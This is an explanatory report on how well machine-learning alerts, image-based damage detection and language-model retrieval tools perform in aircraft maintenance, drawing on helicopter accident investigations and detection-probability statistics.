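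A model can also lose accuracy more gradually, as aircraft, parts or routes come to differ from those in the training data. This is called model drift. Sindewald and colleagues expect drift in alerts based on machine learning, and recommend that engineers set limits for it early and monitor it.

Noticing drift requires someone to keep measuring performance. According to the Boeing engineers, companies often measure it too early or not at all. They propose ranking alerts first by how often airlines act on them, then calculating precision and recall only for the worst performers, because this takes a lot of work with removal records and logbooks. This is a practical way to manage thousands of alerts, but it is much better at finding false alarms than missed defects. A missed defect produces no alert for the airline to reject, so an alert that missed half of all failures could still rank well.

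The paper gives no precision or recall for the valve alerts and leaves quantitative results to future work. Boeing also describes a 787 case in which an airline found a pattern in flight data that indicated wear in a motor-driven compressor. Boeing helped validate the pattern and built an on-board alert, but again published no error rates. Both cases are good evidence that engineers can predict a particular fault once they understand it, but they don't show how many other faults go undetected.

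### Why the records can mislead

Aircraft parts rarely fail, and airlines try to replace them before they do, so developers have few failures on which to train and test a model. If a developer has 20 recorded faults and sets aside a quarter of them for testing, the test set contains only five. Missing one gives a recall of 80% and missing two gives 60%, so the result depends heavily on luck.

If a mechanic removes a part early, nobody learns when it would have failed. A model trained on removals may therefore learn when mechanics tend to remove parts rather than when parts fail. A workshop can help by disassembling the part and reporting its condition, but the manufacturer, the airline and the workshop each hold some of the data and, as El Mir and colleagues note, are often unwilling to share it. They suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a common model without handing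 over their raw records. This could add known failures to the training data, but it can't supply examples of a failure that nobody has recorded.

Sensors fail too. A sensor that gradually starts to read too high can make a working valve look faulty, while one that reads too low can hide a real fault. If engineers don't notice the error and retrain the model on recent flights, it may learn to treat the bad readings as normal.

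Some damage produces no signal that the installed sensors can pick up, which makes the absence of an alert easy to misread. In the example of 100,000 checks, the absence of an alert is quite strong evidence of health, because it lowers a component's chance of being faulty from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 99,000. But if another ten faulty components had a kind of crack that no sensor can detect, the absence of an alert would give the engineer practically no information about those cracks. The system's true recall would be 19 out of 30, or 63%, yet its developers would still report 95% because they counted only the faults they knew about. Under maintenance credit, there might be no inspection to reveal the undetected cracks.

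### G-REDL: 837 warnings and one particle

On 1 April 2009 the main rotor came off a Super Puma helicopter, registered G-REDL, as it flew from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen. All 16 people on board died. *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), the official British investigation, traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the planet gears, which circle a central gear in the upper part of the main rotor gearbox. The inside of each planet gear is also the outer track of its bearing, so damage that starts in the bearing can spread through the gear.

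G-REDL had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) with 18 vibration sensors, but only one of them covered the two sets of planet gears. The vibration from a damaged bearing is faint, and vibration from other moving parts can mask it. HUMS calculated 98 indicators for this part of the gearbox. Only 18 of them had thresholds that could trigger an alert, and none of those 18 was for a bearing. The manufacturer relied mainly on metal debris to reveal bearing damage. A magnetic chip detector near the planet gears sent HUMS a warning if metal bridged a gap of about 2.3 mm for 15 seconds.

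On 24 March, HUMS recorded 667 of these warnings, but nobody saw them. The data card had not closed down properly, probably because more than ten hours of running had filled it, and when that happened the ground computer displayed no alerts. The operator had seen cards lock up before but said it had not known the full consequences.

HUMS recorded another 170 warnings on 25 March, and this time the ground computer displayed the alerts. Engineers checked the detector and found nothing, then checked again and found one particle 2.88 mm long. The maintenance manual required them to open the upper part of the gearbox and look for more debris on a ring of magnets inside, but they did not. Instead, they telephoned the manufacturer, because an odd vibration trend in another gear made the problem look complicated.

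The two sides later remembered the conversation differently. The manufacturer's specialist believed several particles had come from the lower part of the gearbox, and the manufacturer assumed the operator had already done the checks in the manual. The engineers assumed the manufacturer's emailed advice covered all they needed to do. Using written descriptions with no pictures, they identified the particle as silver or cadmium plating, which the instructions called "unimportant". They cancelled a plan to replace the gearbox. The particle was in fact steel from the gear that broke 36 flying hours later.

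The odd vibration trend turned out to be an error in the ground computer, but it helped divert the engineers from a real warning, the particle. Jarvis and Sleight thought that if the engineers had found only the particle, they would probably have followed the manual without calling anyone.

Over the next 31 flying hours, engineers checked the detectors each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. They found no more particles, and HUMS recorded no more warnings. But the ring of magnets that designers had added to keep debris out of the lower gearbox also made debris less likely to reach a detector, so the clean checks were less reassuring than they must have seemed. The warnings resumed about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but HUMS stored them for engineers to download after landing. The crew never saw them, and the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable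 seconds before the first cockpit warning.

To test whether better software would have caught the fault, investigators asked GE Aviation to run its anomaly detector on G-REDL's data. The detector had learned the normal vibration pattern from a fleet of gearboxes and had outperformed the usual thresholds in two trials, but it found no anomaly related to the failed gear. More sophisticated analysis could not recover a signal that the indicators did not contain. The test was imperfect, however, because some of the bearing data were invalid. HUMS had used incorrect gear ratios for one type of analysis, and a sensor change in 2007 meant that some readings came from a different gearbox.

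### LN-OJF: nothing to notice

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off another Super Puma, LN-OJF, off the Norwegian coast, killing all 13 people on board. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), a planet gear had again broken from fatigue, but this time there had been no warning to miss or misread. LN-OJF had 25 vibration sensors, and its gearbox vibrated less than the fleet average. Mechanics had inspected the chip detectors six times since installing the gearbox 260 flying hours earlier and had found nothing.

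The crack had grown mostly beneath the surface. Before the final break-up, the damaged area shed about 28 mm² of metal, while the manual allowed 50 mm² of collected debris before mechanics had to remove the gearbox. Tests that the manufacturer began after the G-REDL accident showed the detection system caught only 12% of the debris. At that rate, it would have caught about 3 mm² of the 28, and the gear would have had to shed more than 400 mm² for the system to collect 50 mm². A single large particle could also have required removal, but only if a detector had caught it.

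After the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer removed the ring of magnets and EASA required more frequent inspections. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway, both considered these measures adequate for detecting damage early. Nobody fully understood how poorly the detectors performed until after the second accident. In *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, issued the same day as the Norwegian report, EASA asked readers to judge its earlier actions by what it knew at the time. It pointed out that the G-REDL investigators had not established the root cause because they never recovered several parts.

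Some of the missing knowledge may have been available in the overhaul workshops. Fewer than 10% of these planet gears reached their intended service life before inspectors rejected them. The manufacturer did not systematically examine the rejected gears and cut open none of those scrapped during overhaul, so nobody knows whether any had hidden cracks. Examining them could have shown how well the monitoring data matched the gears' actual condition. Jarvis and Sleight had already reported that laboratory examinations of two damaged gears, removed in 2005 and 2009, found nothing unusual, although photographs of the cut gears later showed cracks beneath the surface.

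The Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended more research into detection, but did not want safety to depend on it. It doubted that anyone could design a warning system for these gears that was effective enough and gave enough warning. It therefore asked EASA to require gearboxes in which no internal failure could be catastrophic, so that a missed defect would no longer cause the loss of the rotor.

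## How well do AI systems find damage in inspection images?

The vibration sensors on the two Super Pumas did not detect the cracks in the gears. An inspection image is more direct evidence because it shows the part itself, but the damage has to be visible in the image and the inspector or software has to detect it. AI software can analyze an image in a fraction of a second and gives the same result each time for the same image. It is harder to establish how much damage the software misses, because few researchers have tested software and inspectors on the same real parts.

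### How software learns to mark damage

People first label a collection of images, usually by drawing a box around each dent, crack or patch of corrosion. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, then predicts where the boxes should go. Training compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts the values to reduce the errors. On a new image, the network draws boxes and gives each one a type and a score, such as "dent, 0.83". The score does not measure how serious the dent is. The software displays only the boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold shows more real damage but also more false alarms.

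The same method works on many kinds of image, but each kind shows different damage. A photograph can show a dent or a surface crack, but not delamination, in which the layers of a composite panel separate beneath an intact surface. Thermography can show delamination by using a lamp to warm the panel and an infrared camera to record it cooling. The surface above a delamination stays warm for longer because the gap slows the flow of heat inwards. Bardis, Avdelidis and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Diagnostics of Aircraft Structures Using Automated Non-Invasive Imaging Techniques*, say thermography can also find corrosion, impact damage and cracks at or near the surface.

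In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends sound into the part, and a crack returns an echo before the far wall does. X-rays pass more easily through a crack than through solid metal, so the crack shows up as a faint line. In a borescope inspection, a technician turns the engine slowly while a camera inside it films each blade as it passes, so the software gets several views of each one.

Sometimes damage leaves no trace in the image. According to *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026), a very tight crack can go from easily visible to undetectable when its angle to the X-ray beam changes by only a few degrees. A better network would not find that crack, but a second X-ray from another angle might.

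### Finding a dent is not the same as judging it

El Mir and colleagues break diagnosis into a series of questions: whether there is damage, where it is, how far it extends, what type it is and how severe it is. A labelled box on a photograph shows that there is damage, where it is and probably what type it is, but it gives only a rough idea of the damage's extent and does not measure its severity. In *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, NASA engineers Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between a flaw, which is an imperfection that may be acceptable, and a defect, which is a flaw that fails the acceptance criteria.

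Suppose software marks a dent 30 mm wide on a part of the fuselage where the repair manual allows dents up to 1 mm deep. A single photograph can give the width if the scale is known, but it is a poor guide to depth. Technicians often measure depth with a dial gauge, but Bardis and colleagues note that this is inaccurate for dents wider than the gauge. Width measurements also vary, because inspectors disagree about where a dent's edge is.

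Better instruments can help a lot with this step. In *Enhancing Aircraft Engine Part Inspection Using a Handheld 3D Scanner*, Aust and Donskoy compared a scanner with a profile projector, which measures a part from its magnified outline. A standard index of how much readings vary because of the instrument and the person using it fell from 39.9% with the projector to 8.5% with the scanner.

Even a perfect measurement of a dent doesn't settle whether the damage is acceptable. The limit may depend on what lies behind the skin, how close the next dent is and any earlier repairs to the area, and the image may show none of these.

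### What does "90% detection" mean?

Large cracks are generally easier to find than small ones, so engineers describe an inspection method with a curve rather than a single figure. The probability-of-detection curve gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. A common form is

POD(*a*) = Φ((*a* − *μ*)/*σ*)

where *a* is the size of the flaw, *μ* is the size that inspectors find half the time, *σ* sets how gradually the curve rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

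Xia and colleagues estimated such a curve from five people's readings of simulated X-ray images of 105 weld cracks. The estimated *μ* was about 33 microns of depth (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and the estimated overall *σ* was about 16 microns. An average inspector would therefore find about one in five cracks that are 20 microns deep, half of those 33 microns deep, and nine in ten of those about 53 microns deep.

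Engineers call the flaw size that a method detects 90% of the time *a*90. Because any test uses a limited number of flaws, they usually quote a more cautious size, *a*90/95, at which they can be 95% confident that the method finds at least 90% of flaws. NASA requires this standard for inspections of metal parts whose fracture could be catastrophic in human spaceflight, and it is also common in aviation.

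The simplest way to show with 95% confidence that a method detects more than 90% of flaws of a given size is to test it on 29 of them and find them all. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 flaws the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

Demonstrating a higher detection rate requires a much larger test. To show a detection rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the software must find every flaw in a test of ln(0.05)/ln(*p*) flaws, which is 299 flaws for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. A claim that software finds 99.9% of dangerous cracks therefore needs a great deal of evidence, and few airlines could assemble 3,000 real cracks of one size.

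AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, warns against inspecting the same 29 cracks twice and counting them as 58. A crack that is hard to see the first time is likely to be hard to see the second time, so the sample size is the number of different cracks. A system that misses one of the 29 fails the test, and a test designed from the start to allow one miss would need 46 cracks. Even a system with a true detection rate of 95% would pass the no-miss test less than a quarter of the time.

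The test must also include undamaged areas. As Koshti and colleagues point out, software that flagged every image would find every flaw, but it would be useless. For tests that record only whether the inspector found each flaw, AFGROW recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones.

Even then, a pass has limited value. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that finding nine flaws in ten contributes only a factor of ten towards the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Damage-tolerance calculations therefore assume that a flaw of the *a*90/95 size is present even when an inspection finds nothing. The *a*90/95 figure also applies only to the materials, equipment and process tested, so an airline that changed the camera or retrained the network could not simply reuse it.

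### How much do human inspectors miss?

The most thorough measurements of human inspection on a real airliner are 30 years old. In the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), 12 experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days inspecting the same Boeing 737 and a set of test panels.

In one task, twelve inspectors looked for cracks growing from beneath rivet heads, on panels with 117 cracks long enough to see. The best inspector found 77 and the worst found 22. Each inspector could have made a false call at 382 places, and the number they made ranged from 2 to 40. Eleven inspectors reached 90% detection at crack lengths between about 4 and 9 mm, but the twelfth reached it only at 23 mm. A typical eddy-current inspection, which finds cracks by their effect on electric currents in the metal, had reached 90% on the same panels at about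 2.5 mm.

Video recordings helped the researchers separate failures of search from failures of decision. For most inspectors, search was the bigger problem. They stopped to examine only 44% to 69% of the crack indications, but usually judged correctly once they had stopped. This is a good argument for using AI as a search aid, because software checks the last rivet in a row as thoroughly as the first.

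The inspector who did worst on the panels had a different problem, and dismissed more than half of the cracks he located. Yet he found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws on the aircraft itself. The researchers thought the cracks in the panels probably did not look the way he expected. A network trained on one kind of crack can similarly fail on cracks that look different.

The size of a crack did not reliably predict whether the inspectors found it on the aircraft. All 12 reported a frame that had cracked right through, but only three reported a clearly visible 0.7-inch crack about five inches above it. At least one inspector saw no point in looking further because the whole frame would need repair anyway. Only five found a bulkhead crack that was probably 8 to 11 inches long, although their instructions identified the location as a typical place for cracks. A fixture and a stiffener hid most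 of the crack.

Wenner and Spencer asked 42 inspectors to examine six areas of a 737 using different versions of the job instructions. Inspectors whose instructions named more specific things to look for found a higher percentage of a selected set of cracks.

The five inspectors in the X-ray study by Xia and colleagues, two of whom were inexperienced, also differed in how deep a crack had to be for them to detect it. The weakest needed cracks about 6 microns deeper than one of the stronger inspectors did. But differences between cracks of the same depth, such as how tightly closed they were and how thick the surrounding weld was, accounted for about nine-tenths of the variance. With only five inspectors this split is rough, but it suggests that replacing people with perfectly consistent software would remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

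Software may have a different advantage with X-rays. A digital detector records about 65,000 shades of grey, and a network can read them all, but an ordinary monitor displays only 256, so an inspector has to choose which part of the range to view. Participants missed far more cracks when Xia and colleagues let them choose for themselves, so the researchers had to rerun the test with fixed settings.

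### Software against people

In an early comparison, *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network and three experienced inspectors on the same 200 ultrasonic images of a steel pipe weld, 86 of them with cracks. The network found every crack, down to 0.9 mm, and made no false calls. The inspectors reliably detected only cracks of at least 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm, and made 917, 36 and 2 false calls respectively.

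The 200 test images were not used in training, but Virkkunen and colleagues had made both the test and training images by altering and moving the signals from the same three real cracks in one pipe. By AFGROW's rule, the sample size is closer to three than to 86, and finding three flaws out of three shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 37%. The researchers said that three cracks were clearly too few and that they did not expect the network, as it stood, to work on cracks in general.

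Aust and Pons (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, got a very different result with real engine parts. They tested 50 people from an engine maintenance company, including 18 who inspected parts every day. The parts were compressor blades from V2500 engines, some sound and others with nicks, dents, bends or tears. They deliberately included many borderline cases, so the scores are lower than they would be in routine work.

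| Inspection | Sample | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of removed blades | 118 images | 76.2% | 48.8% (conventional image processing) |
| Borescope images | 20 images | 63.8% | 47.4% (AI) |
| Blades held in the hand | 26 blades | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

The AI was a commercial prototype that another developer had trained. It raised false alarms about half as often as people did, but it missed every bent blade and many nicks and dents. It sometimes marked harmless deposits as damage while missing real damage that looked similar. Poor lighting made damage harder for it to find, and it seemed to do worse with damage near the corners of an image.

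The test used only 20 images, so one different answer would have changed the AI's score by about five percentage points. They were also still images, whereas borescope video would have given the software several views of each blade. More views would help with a nick in shadow, but probably less with a bend that the network had never learned to recognise. The prototype is now almost five years old, so its score is a poor estimate of what current software can do, but the kinds of damage it missed are still worth testing.

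People were much less consistent than the three technologies. They agreed with their own earlier judgments 82.5% of the time and with one another only 15.4% of the time, while each technology gave the same result on every repeat. Consistency also has a drawback, because software that misses a bend today will probably miss it again at the next inspection.

The 3D scanner did best because it measured the blade's shape instead of relying on a picture. It took about 55 seconds per blade, compared with 22 for a person, and it can't scan blades inside an assembled engine. The researchers did not test it on blades with dirt built up on the edges, a common cause of false alarms.

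### Drones and other recent trials

Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 is about capturing images, or processing them with AI, in settings unlike an airliner in service. Drones are the clearest example. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* reports that several companies have gained acceptance from their aviation authorities for drone-based inspections, and that AI could help inspectors assess the images faster. At Delta Air Lines, according to the mapping company Esri, semi-autonomous drones take the pictures and human inspectors examine them. Approval of that arrangement is evidence that the pictures are good enough for a person to use, but it is little evidence of how well software would read them. In *Autonomous Inspection* (2026), Boeing and the drone company Proxim describe their work on drones for general visual inspection of airframes.

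Fixed cameras are another option. *Automated Multi-Camera Inspection System for Aircraft* (Rice, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses several cameras and AI to look for missing and damaged components, and reports a demonstration on a large aircraft model. A model is a sensible first test, but it probably lacks much of the dirt, wear and old repair work that make working aircraft hard to inspect.

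AI use is further along in manufacturing. Avio Aero (2026), a GE Aerospace company, uses AI in production to help review CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays) of new turbine blades for the GE9X engine. The engineer who led the work cites lower cost, shorter lead times and less repetitive reviewing for inspectors. New blades from one factory, all scanned the same way, should be easier for AI to check than blades with years of different wear.

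*Seeing the Unseen* (2025) tested AI on a related problem, inspecting wind turbine blades, using 110 labelled images of healthy blades and blades with surface, environmental or structural damage. Its system combines a model that handles both images and text with a search for relevant reference material, so it needs no training on the specific task. When the researchers limited the search to text alone or images alone, the system failed systematically on particular categories of damage. They also found that conventional detectors performed poorly with unfamiliar imaging conditions and types of damage.

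None of these projects can replace a detection test on the airline's own kind of aircraft. Such a test would need real damage from service, plenty of undamaged areas, and cracks that don't appear in the training data. Inspectors would have to read the same images. Xia and colleagues suggest using realistic simulated images to evaluate a system in which software picks out suspicious regions and a person makes the final decision. Simulation would make it affordable to include hundreds of different cracks, provided that engineers first checked the simulated images against real ones.

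### How a good average can hide a dangerous crack

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 damaged areas: 900 dents, 80 patches of corrosion and 20 cracks. The software finds 891 of the dents, 79 of the corroded patches and 10 of the cracks. Its overall detection rate is 98%, yet it misses half the cracks, which may be the only damage in the set that could destroy an aircraft. Reporting the rate for each type of damage would show this, although 20 cracks are too few to establish with confidence that software detects 90% of cracks.

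Developers can do little about some of this imbalance, because dents are common and dangerous cracks are rare. *J-DDL* (2025), which describes a system for finding surface damage on fighter aircraft, identifies the shortage of aircraft image datasets as a main obstacle and presents a new dataset to help address it.

Small cracks are also hard to photograph. Visual inspections aim to find cracks at least 12.7 mm long, according to a source cited in *Techno-Economic analysis for Smart Hangar inspection operations* (2025). If a drone's image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers two metres of fuselage, each pixel covers half a millimetre. A 12.7 mm crack would be about 25 pixels long, but if it were 0.05 mm wide, it would fill only a tenth of each pixel's width and might appear as a very faint line or not at all. The same image could show a 10 mm dent clearly, so a test consisting mostly of dents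 would overstate how well the camera captures cracks.

Conditions in the hangar may also differ from those in the training images. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang, 2026) notes that most engine-blade detectors assume fairly stable image conditions, and proposes software that adapts to new images while in use. This could help with a different engine or dimmer light, but it makes the software harder to approve, since the version in use would no longer be exactly the one that passed the detection test. Unfamiliar repairs can also cause errors. A network trained on few images of riveted patches may flag a patch's edges as damage, or treat a crack beside it as part of the repair.

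An image also leaves out everything an inspector learns by touch. The industry definition of a general visual inspection, which Bardis and colleagues quote, requires the inspector to be within touching distance. In the blade study, people scored 84.0% with the blade in their hands and 76.2% from photographs, although the two samples differed.

Software can't find damage in places the camera never covered. If the images cover 90% of the area and the software finds 98% of the damage they show, it finds about 88% of the damage overall, assuming the damage is evenly spread. Often it isn't, because cracks can start in places that are hard to photograph, such as the back of a bracket or the inside of a joint. In the FAA study, one inspector did not reach the areas containing 19 of the 64 flaws listed on the aircraft, and the researchers recorded those areas as "not inspected" instead of counting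 the flaws as misses. An AI system needs to keep the same kind of record, because a list of the damage it found doesn't show whether it photographed the other panels.

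## What can go wrong when language models advise on repairs?

Once an inspector or a camera has found damage, a technician has to look up what the manual allows. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that technicians spend 20% to 40% of their time searching for maintenance information. One A320 job involving a connector in the anti-skid brakes required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Some technicians start work without reading the whole procedure, so a tool that found the right page quickly could improve safety as well as save time.

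Language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words, can help search for information and then write an answer. The danger is that a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one.

### From a question to an answer

Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Ha and colleagues built one for the 961-page manual of the Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. Their software divides an image of each page into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, so that patches and words with related meanings get similar numbers. It converts the technician's question in the same way and scores each page by

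score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ)

where *q*ᵢ represents word *i* of the question and *p*ⱼ represents patch *j* of the page. In other words, the software finds the best match on the page for each word and adds up the results. It passes the five highest-scoring pages to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, which writes the answer. The whole process took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

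The researchers tested the search with 400 questions written by another AI model and checked by experts. The right page came first 69% of the time and appeared in the top five 93% of the time. For diagrams, the figures were 47% and 84%. The search relied on a small model from 2024, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest. The errors are more instructive because several arose from what the software gave the language model to read.

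### How a genuine manual leads to wrong advice

When the researchers asked how to remove a radio antenna, the search returned a diagram of the antenna but not the page with the removal procedure. GPT-4.1 made up a procedure from the diagram. It left out the manual's first step, setting the master switch to off, and said to disconnect the cable first instead of last. An experienced technician might have noticed the errors, but one who had never done the job would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

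A search can also find the right procedure and miss its warning. The instructions for installing one avionics unit began on page 333 of the Cessna manual, and the caution came on page 336, after two figures. The software treated every page as a separate item, so it retrieved the start of the instructions without the caution. Someone leafing through the manual would probably have seen the caution.

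Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, found the same weakness in a system that answers maintenance questions about a piston engine and suggests tools for each job. For removing a cylinder, the system listed the correct hand tools but did not retrieve the full procedure. A correct tool list could make such an answer look more complete than it is.

Sometimes the software retrieves an accurate passage that applies to a different aircraft. Suppose the manual allows the original hot-air valve six seconds to close and a modified version only four. If the software retrieves the six-second limit for an aircraft with the modified valve, a technician will pass a valve that takes five seconds, even though it should fail. The answer would cite a real page and quote it correctly. To prevent this, the software needs the aircraft's modification record and a way to exclude pages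 that don't apply.

An out-of-date manual can cause the same mistake. Ha and colleagues note that someone must rebuild the search index whenever the manufacturer revises the manual.

Invented or altered values are hard to detect with the usual scores. Ha and colleagues reported that their tool's answers were 87% similar in meaning to the correct ones, which does not mean that 87% were correct. One answer that gave the right torque for a fitting, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, also scored 87%. Changing one digit would probably have barely affected the score, but it could have led the mechanic to overtighten the fitting.

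Another measure is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved text supports. *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* (Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 83% for a tool that searched 50 airworthiness directives, the FAA's mandatory orders to correct unsafe conditions. The tool used a very small language model from 2024, chosen to run offline on a cheap device, so the score is weak evidence about current models.

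When the researchers asked how to deal with burning fibreglass insulation, the answer merged remedies from several directives. The model recommended protecting and rerouting wires when it ran on the small device, but reworking or replacing air ducts within six years when it ran on a laptop. A merged answer can be wrong for the aircraft even if every step comes from a real directive.

Counting supported statements also fails to detect omissions, so an answer can score 100% even if it lacks the fact that makes the job urgent. For a question about a loose seatback, the small device's answer gave the repair but left out the 30-day deadline that the laptop's answer included.

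Summaries of an aircraft's defect history can fail in the same way. Suppose the technical log records a slow valve, a replacement, and then another slow valve. The summary "slow valve, replaced" accurately describes the first two entries but omits the third, which suggests that the original valve may not have been the cause. People make this mistake too. Boeing left the cracked lug out of its 2008 letter about the MD-11.

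### A likely diagnosis can end the search

A plausible explanation is most dangerous when it stops people from looking for another, as happened when G-REDL's engineers mistook a steel particle for harmless plating. A language model could have the same effect by suggesting a similarly plausible match.

*Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista, 2026) tested how well software can classify defects from short written descriptions. The test used 4,430 reports from 2021 to 2023, covering 290 combinations of aircraft make and model, from the FAA's Service Difficulty Reporting System, a database of aircraft failures and defects. For each report, the software had to predict the code for the system or component involved, find similar past cases, and refer the report to a person when uncertain.

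The researchers sorted the reports by date, trained the software on the first 70%, used the next 10% for calibration and tested it on the last 20%, or about 886 reports. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because software in service always handles defects that occur after its training.

The software's first choice matched the recorded code 51% of the time. A screen showing its top three choices would have left out the recorded code in 32% of cases. When the software searched for precedents, its top ten results included a matching case 69% of the time. Its performance tended to fall at maintenance stations left out of the training data.

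The software that chose the codes was a simple classifier that weighs the words in a description, not a language model that writes answers. A current language model might do considerably better. But even matching every recorded code would fall well short of a diagnosis, because a code can direct a technician to the air system without showing whether the fault is a torn seal or a bad sensor. The recorded code may also be wrong, since the quality of these reports varies.

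### A set of answers with a stated error rate

Instead of relying on one uncertain guess, Dela Peña and colleagues used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible codes intended to include the right one at a chosen rate, in this case 90%. The standard method works as follows, using the approximate size of their calibration group:

1. For each of the 443 calibration reports, calculate how poorly the classifier rated the recorded code, for example as one minus its score.
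2. Sort these values from best to worst and take the 400th as the limit.
3. For a new defect, return every code whose value is within that limit.

If the new report is similar to the calibration reports, the value for its correct code is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 444 values. The chance that it falls in the first 400 is 400/444, or just over 90%. This works even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier needs longer lists to reach the target. Longer lists can be less useful to a technician, and a list of every code would be useless even though it always included the right one.

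In the test, the sets included the recorded code 91.9% of the time, so about 72 of the 886 sets left it out.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration reports and new reports together would not change the probabilities. A new aircraft type, a new failure mode or a station that describes defects differently can break this assumption. Reports in date order may not satisfy it either, because fleets and reporting habits change. The 91.9% result is good evidence that any such changes did little harm during the study period, but it does not guarantee the same rate for another airline or next year.

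Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all defects, so it can be met even if the results are poor for dangerous ones. If the sets included the right code for only 40% of the most dangerous 5% of defects, and for 93% of the rest, the overall rate would still be about 90%. The rate also applies to each defect separately. For an aircraft with five unrelated defects, the chance that all five sets include the right code is only about 59% if the errors are independent.

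### Right once or right every time?

Current models are much better than those in many maintenance studies, but they are still not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every version in a group correctly on repeated tries.

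Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The questions were about everyday scenes, such as how many coffee mugs had no steam rising from them, and the researchers chose questions where a failure would be surprising. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would misread a wiring diagram, but they are a good reason to test models on diagrams separately and to ask each question in several ways.

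Small error rates add up over a shift. If a technician looks up 20 things and each answer has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 54%, assuming independent errors. But the errors may not be independent, and every technician who asks the same difficult question may get the same wrong answer.

Asking the same question again can expose random errors, but it is much less useful when the error comes from the search. The search would probably return the same five pages for the antenna question each time, so several answers could match and all leave out the master switch.

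### Quoting, recommending and changing the records

How easily a person can catch these errors depends on what the tool is allowed to do. The times below are rough illustrations for the slow valve.

| What the tool does | What a person can check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the manual | Whether the passage is complete, current and applies to this aircraft | About two minutes |
| Recommends a repair | Whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and rules out other causes | An hour or more if it needs new tests |
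| Writes to maintenance records | Whether each entry matches its source and the work on the aircraft | Minutes per entry, or much longer if someone must inspect the aircraft |

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a tool in which the language model only puts the titles of up to 50 tasks in order and writes no advice. The technician opens the chosen task in the airline's usual manual viewer, so the model can't invent a step or a torque value. Jo argues that the rules require technicians to read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version means the same thing.

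Ten licensed technicians tried the tool in 197 searches. The right task appeared in the top ten results 91% of the time, and a search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that their usual methods took about six minutes, and had taken about 15 minutes early in their careers. An experienced technician could therefore spend two minutes checking and still save a useful amount of time.

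However, the researchers had given the technicians the official title of each task, which helped them recognise the right result. A technician in a hangar might have to choose between "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" without that help. The tool also did not account for the aircraft's configuration.

*SEBRAG* (2025) describes using a language model to extract an answer from the source text instead of writing one. This should prevent invented values, but an exact quotation can still come from the wrong page or stop just before a caution.

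A recommendation to replace the valve is harder to check, because the technician can't confirm from the manual that the valve caused the warning. The technician may need to time the valve, test its sensor and read the original log entries. The tool then saves little more than the time it would have taken to decide where to start. Skipping the tests saves more time but exposes the technician to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The recommendation would be easier to challenge if the tool also listed other possible causes and a test to distinguish them.

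An agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions, such as searching the records, closing a defect and ordering a part. In *AviationLMM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a general-purpose aviation model that could support agents. Most of these researchers work for a technology subsidiary of China Southern Airlines. They acknowledge that few aviation systems yet combine estimates of uncertainty, traceable evidence and auditable explanations.

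If an agent only drafts maintenance entries, a person can check each one against its source before it takes effect. If the agent writes directly to the maintenance records, the aircraft may leave before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose the agent makes 200 entries overnight and two are wrong. Checking all 200 at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes. Checking a random 20 would take 40 minutes but would have an 81% chance of missing both errors.

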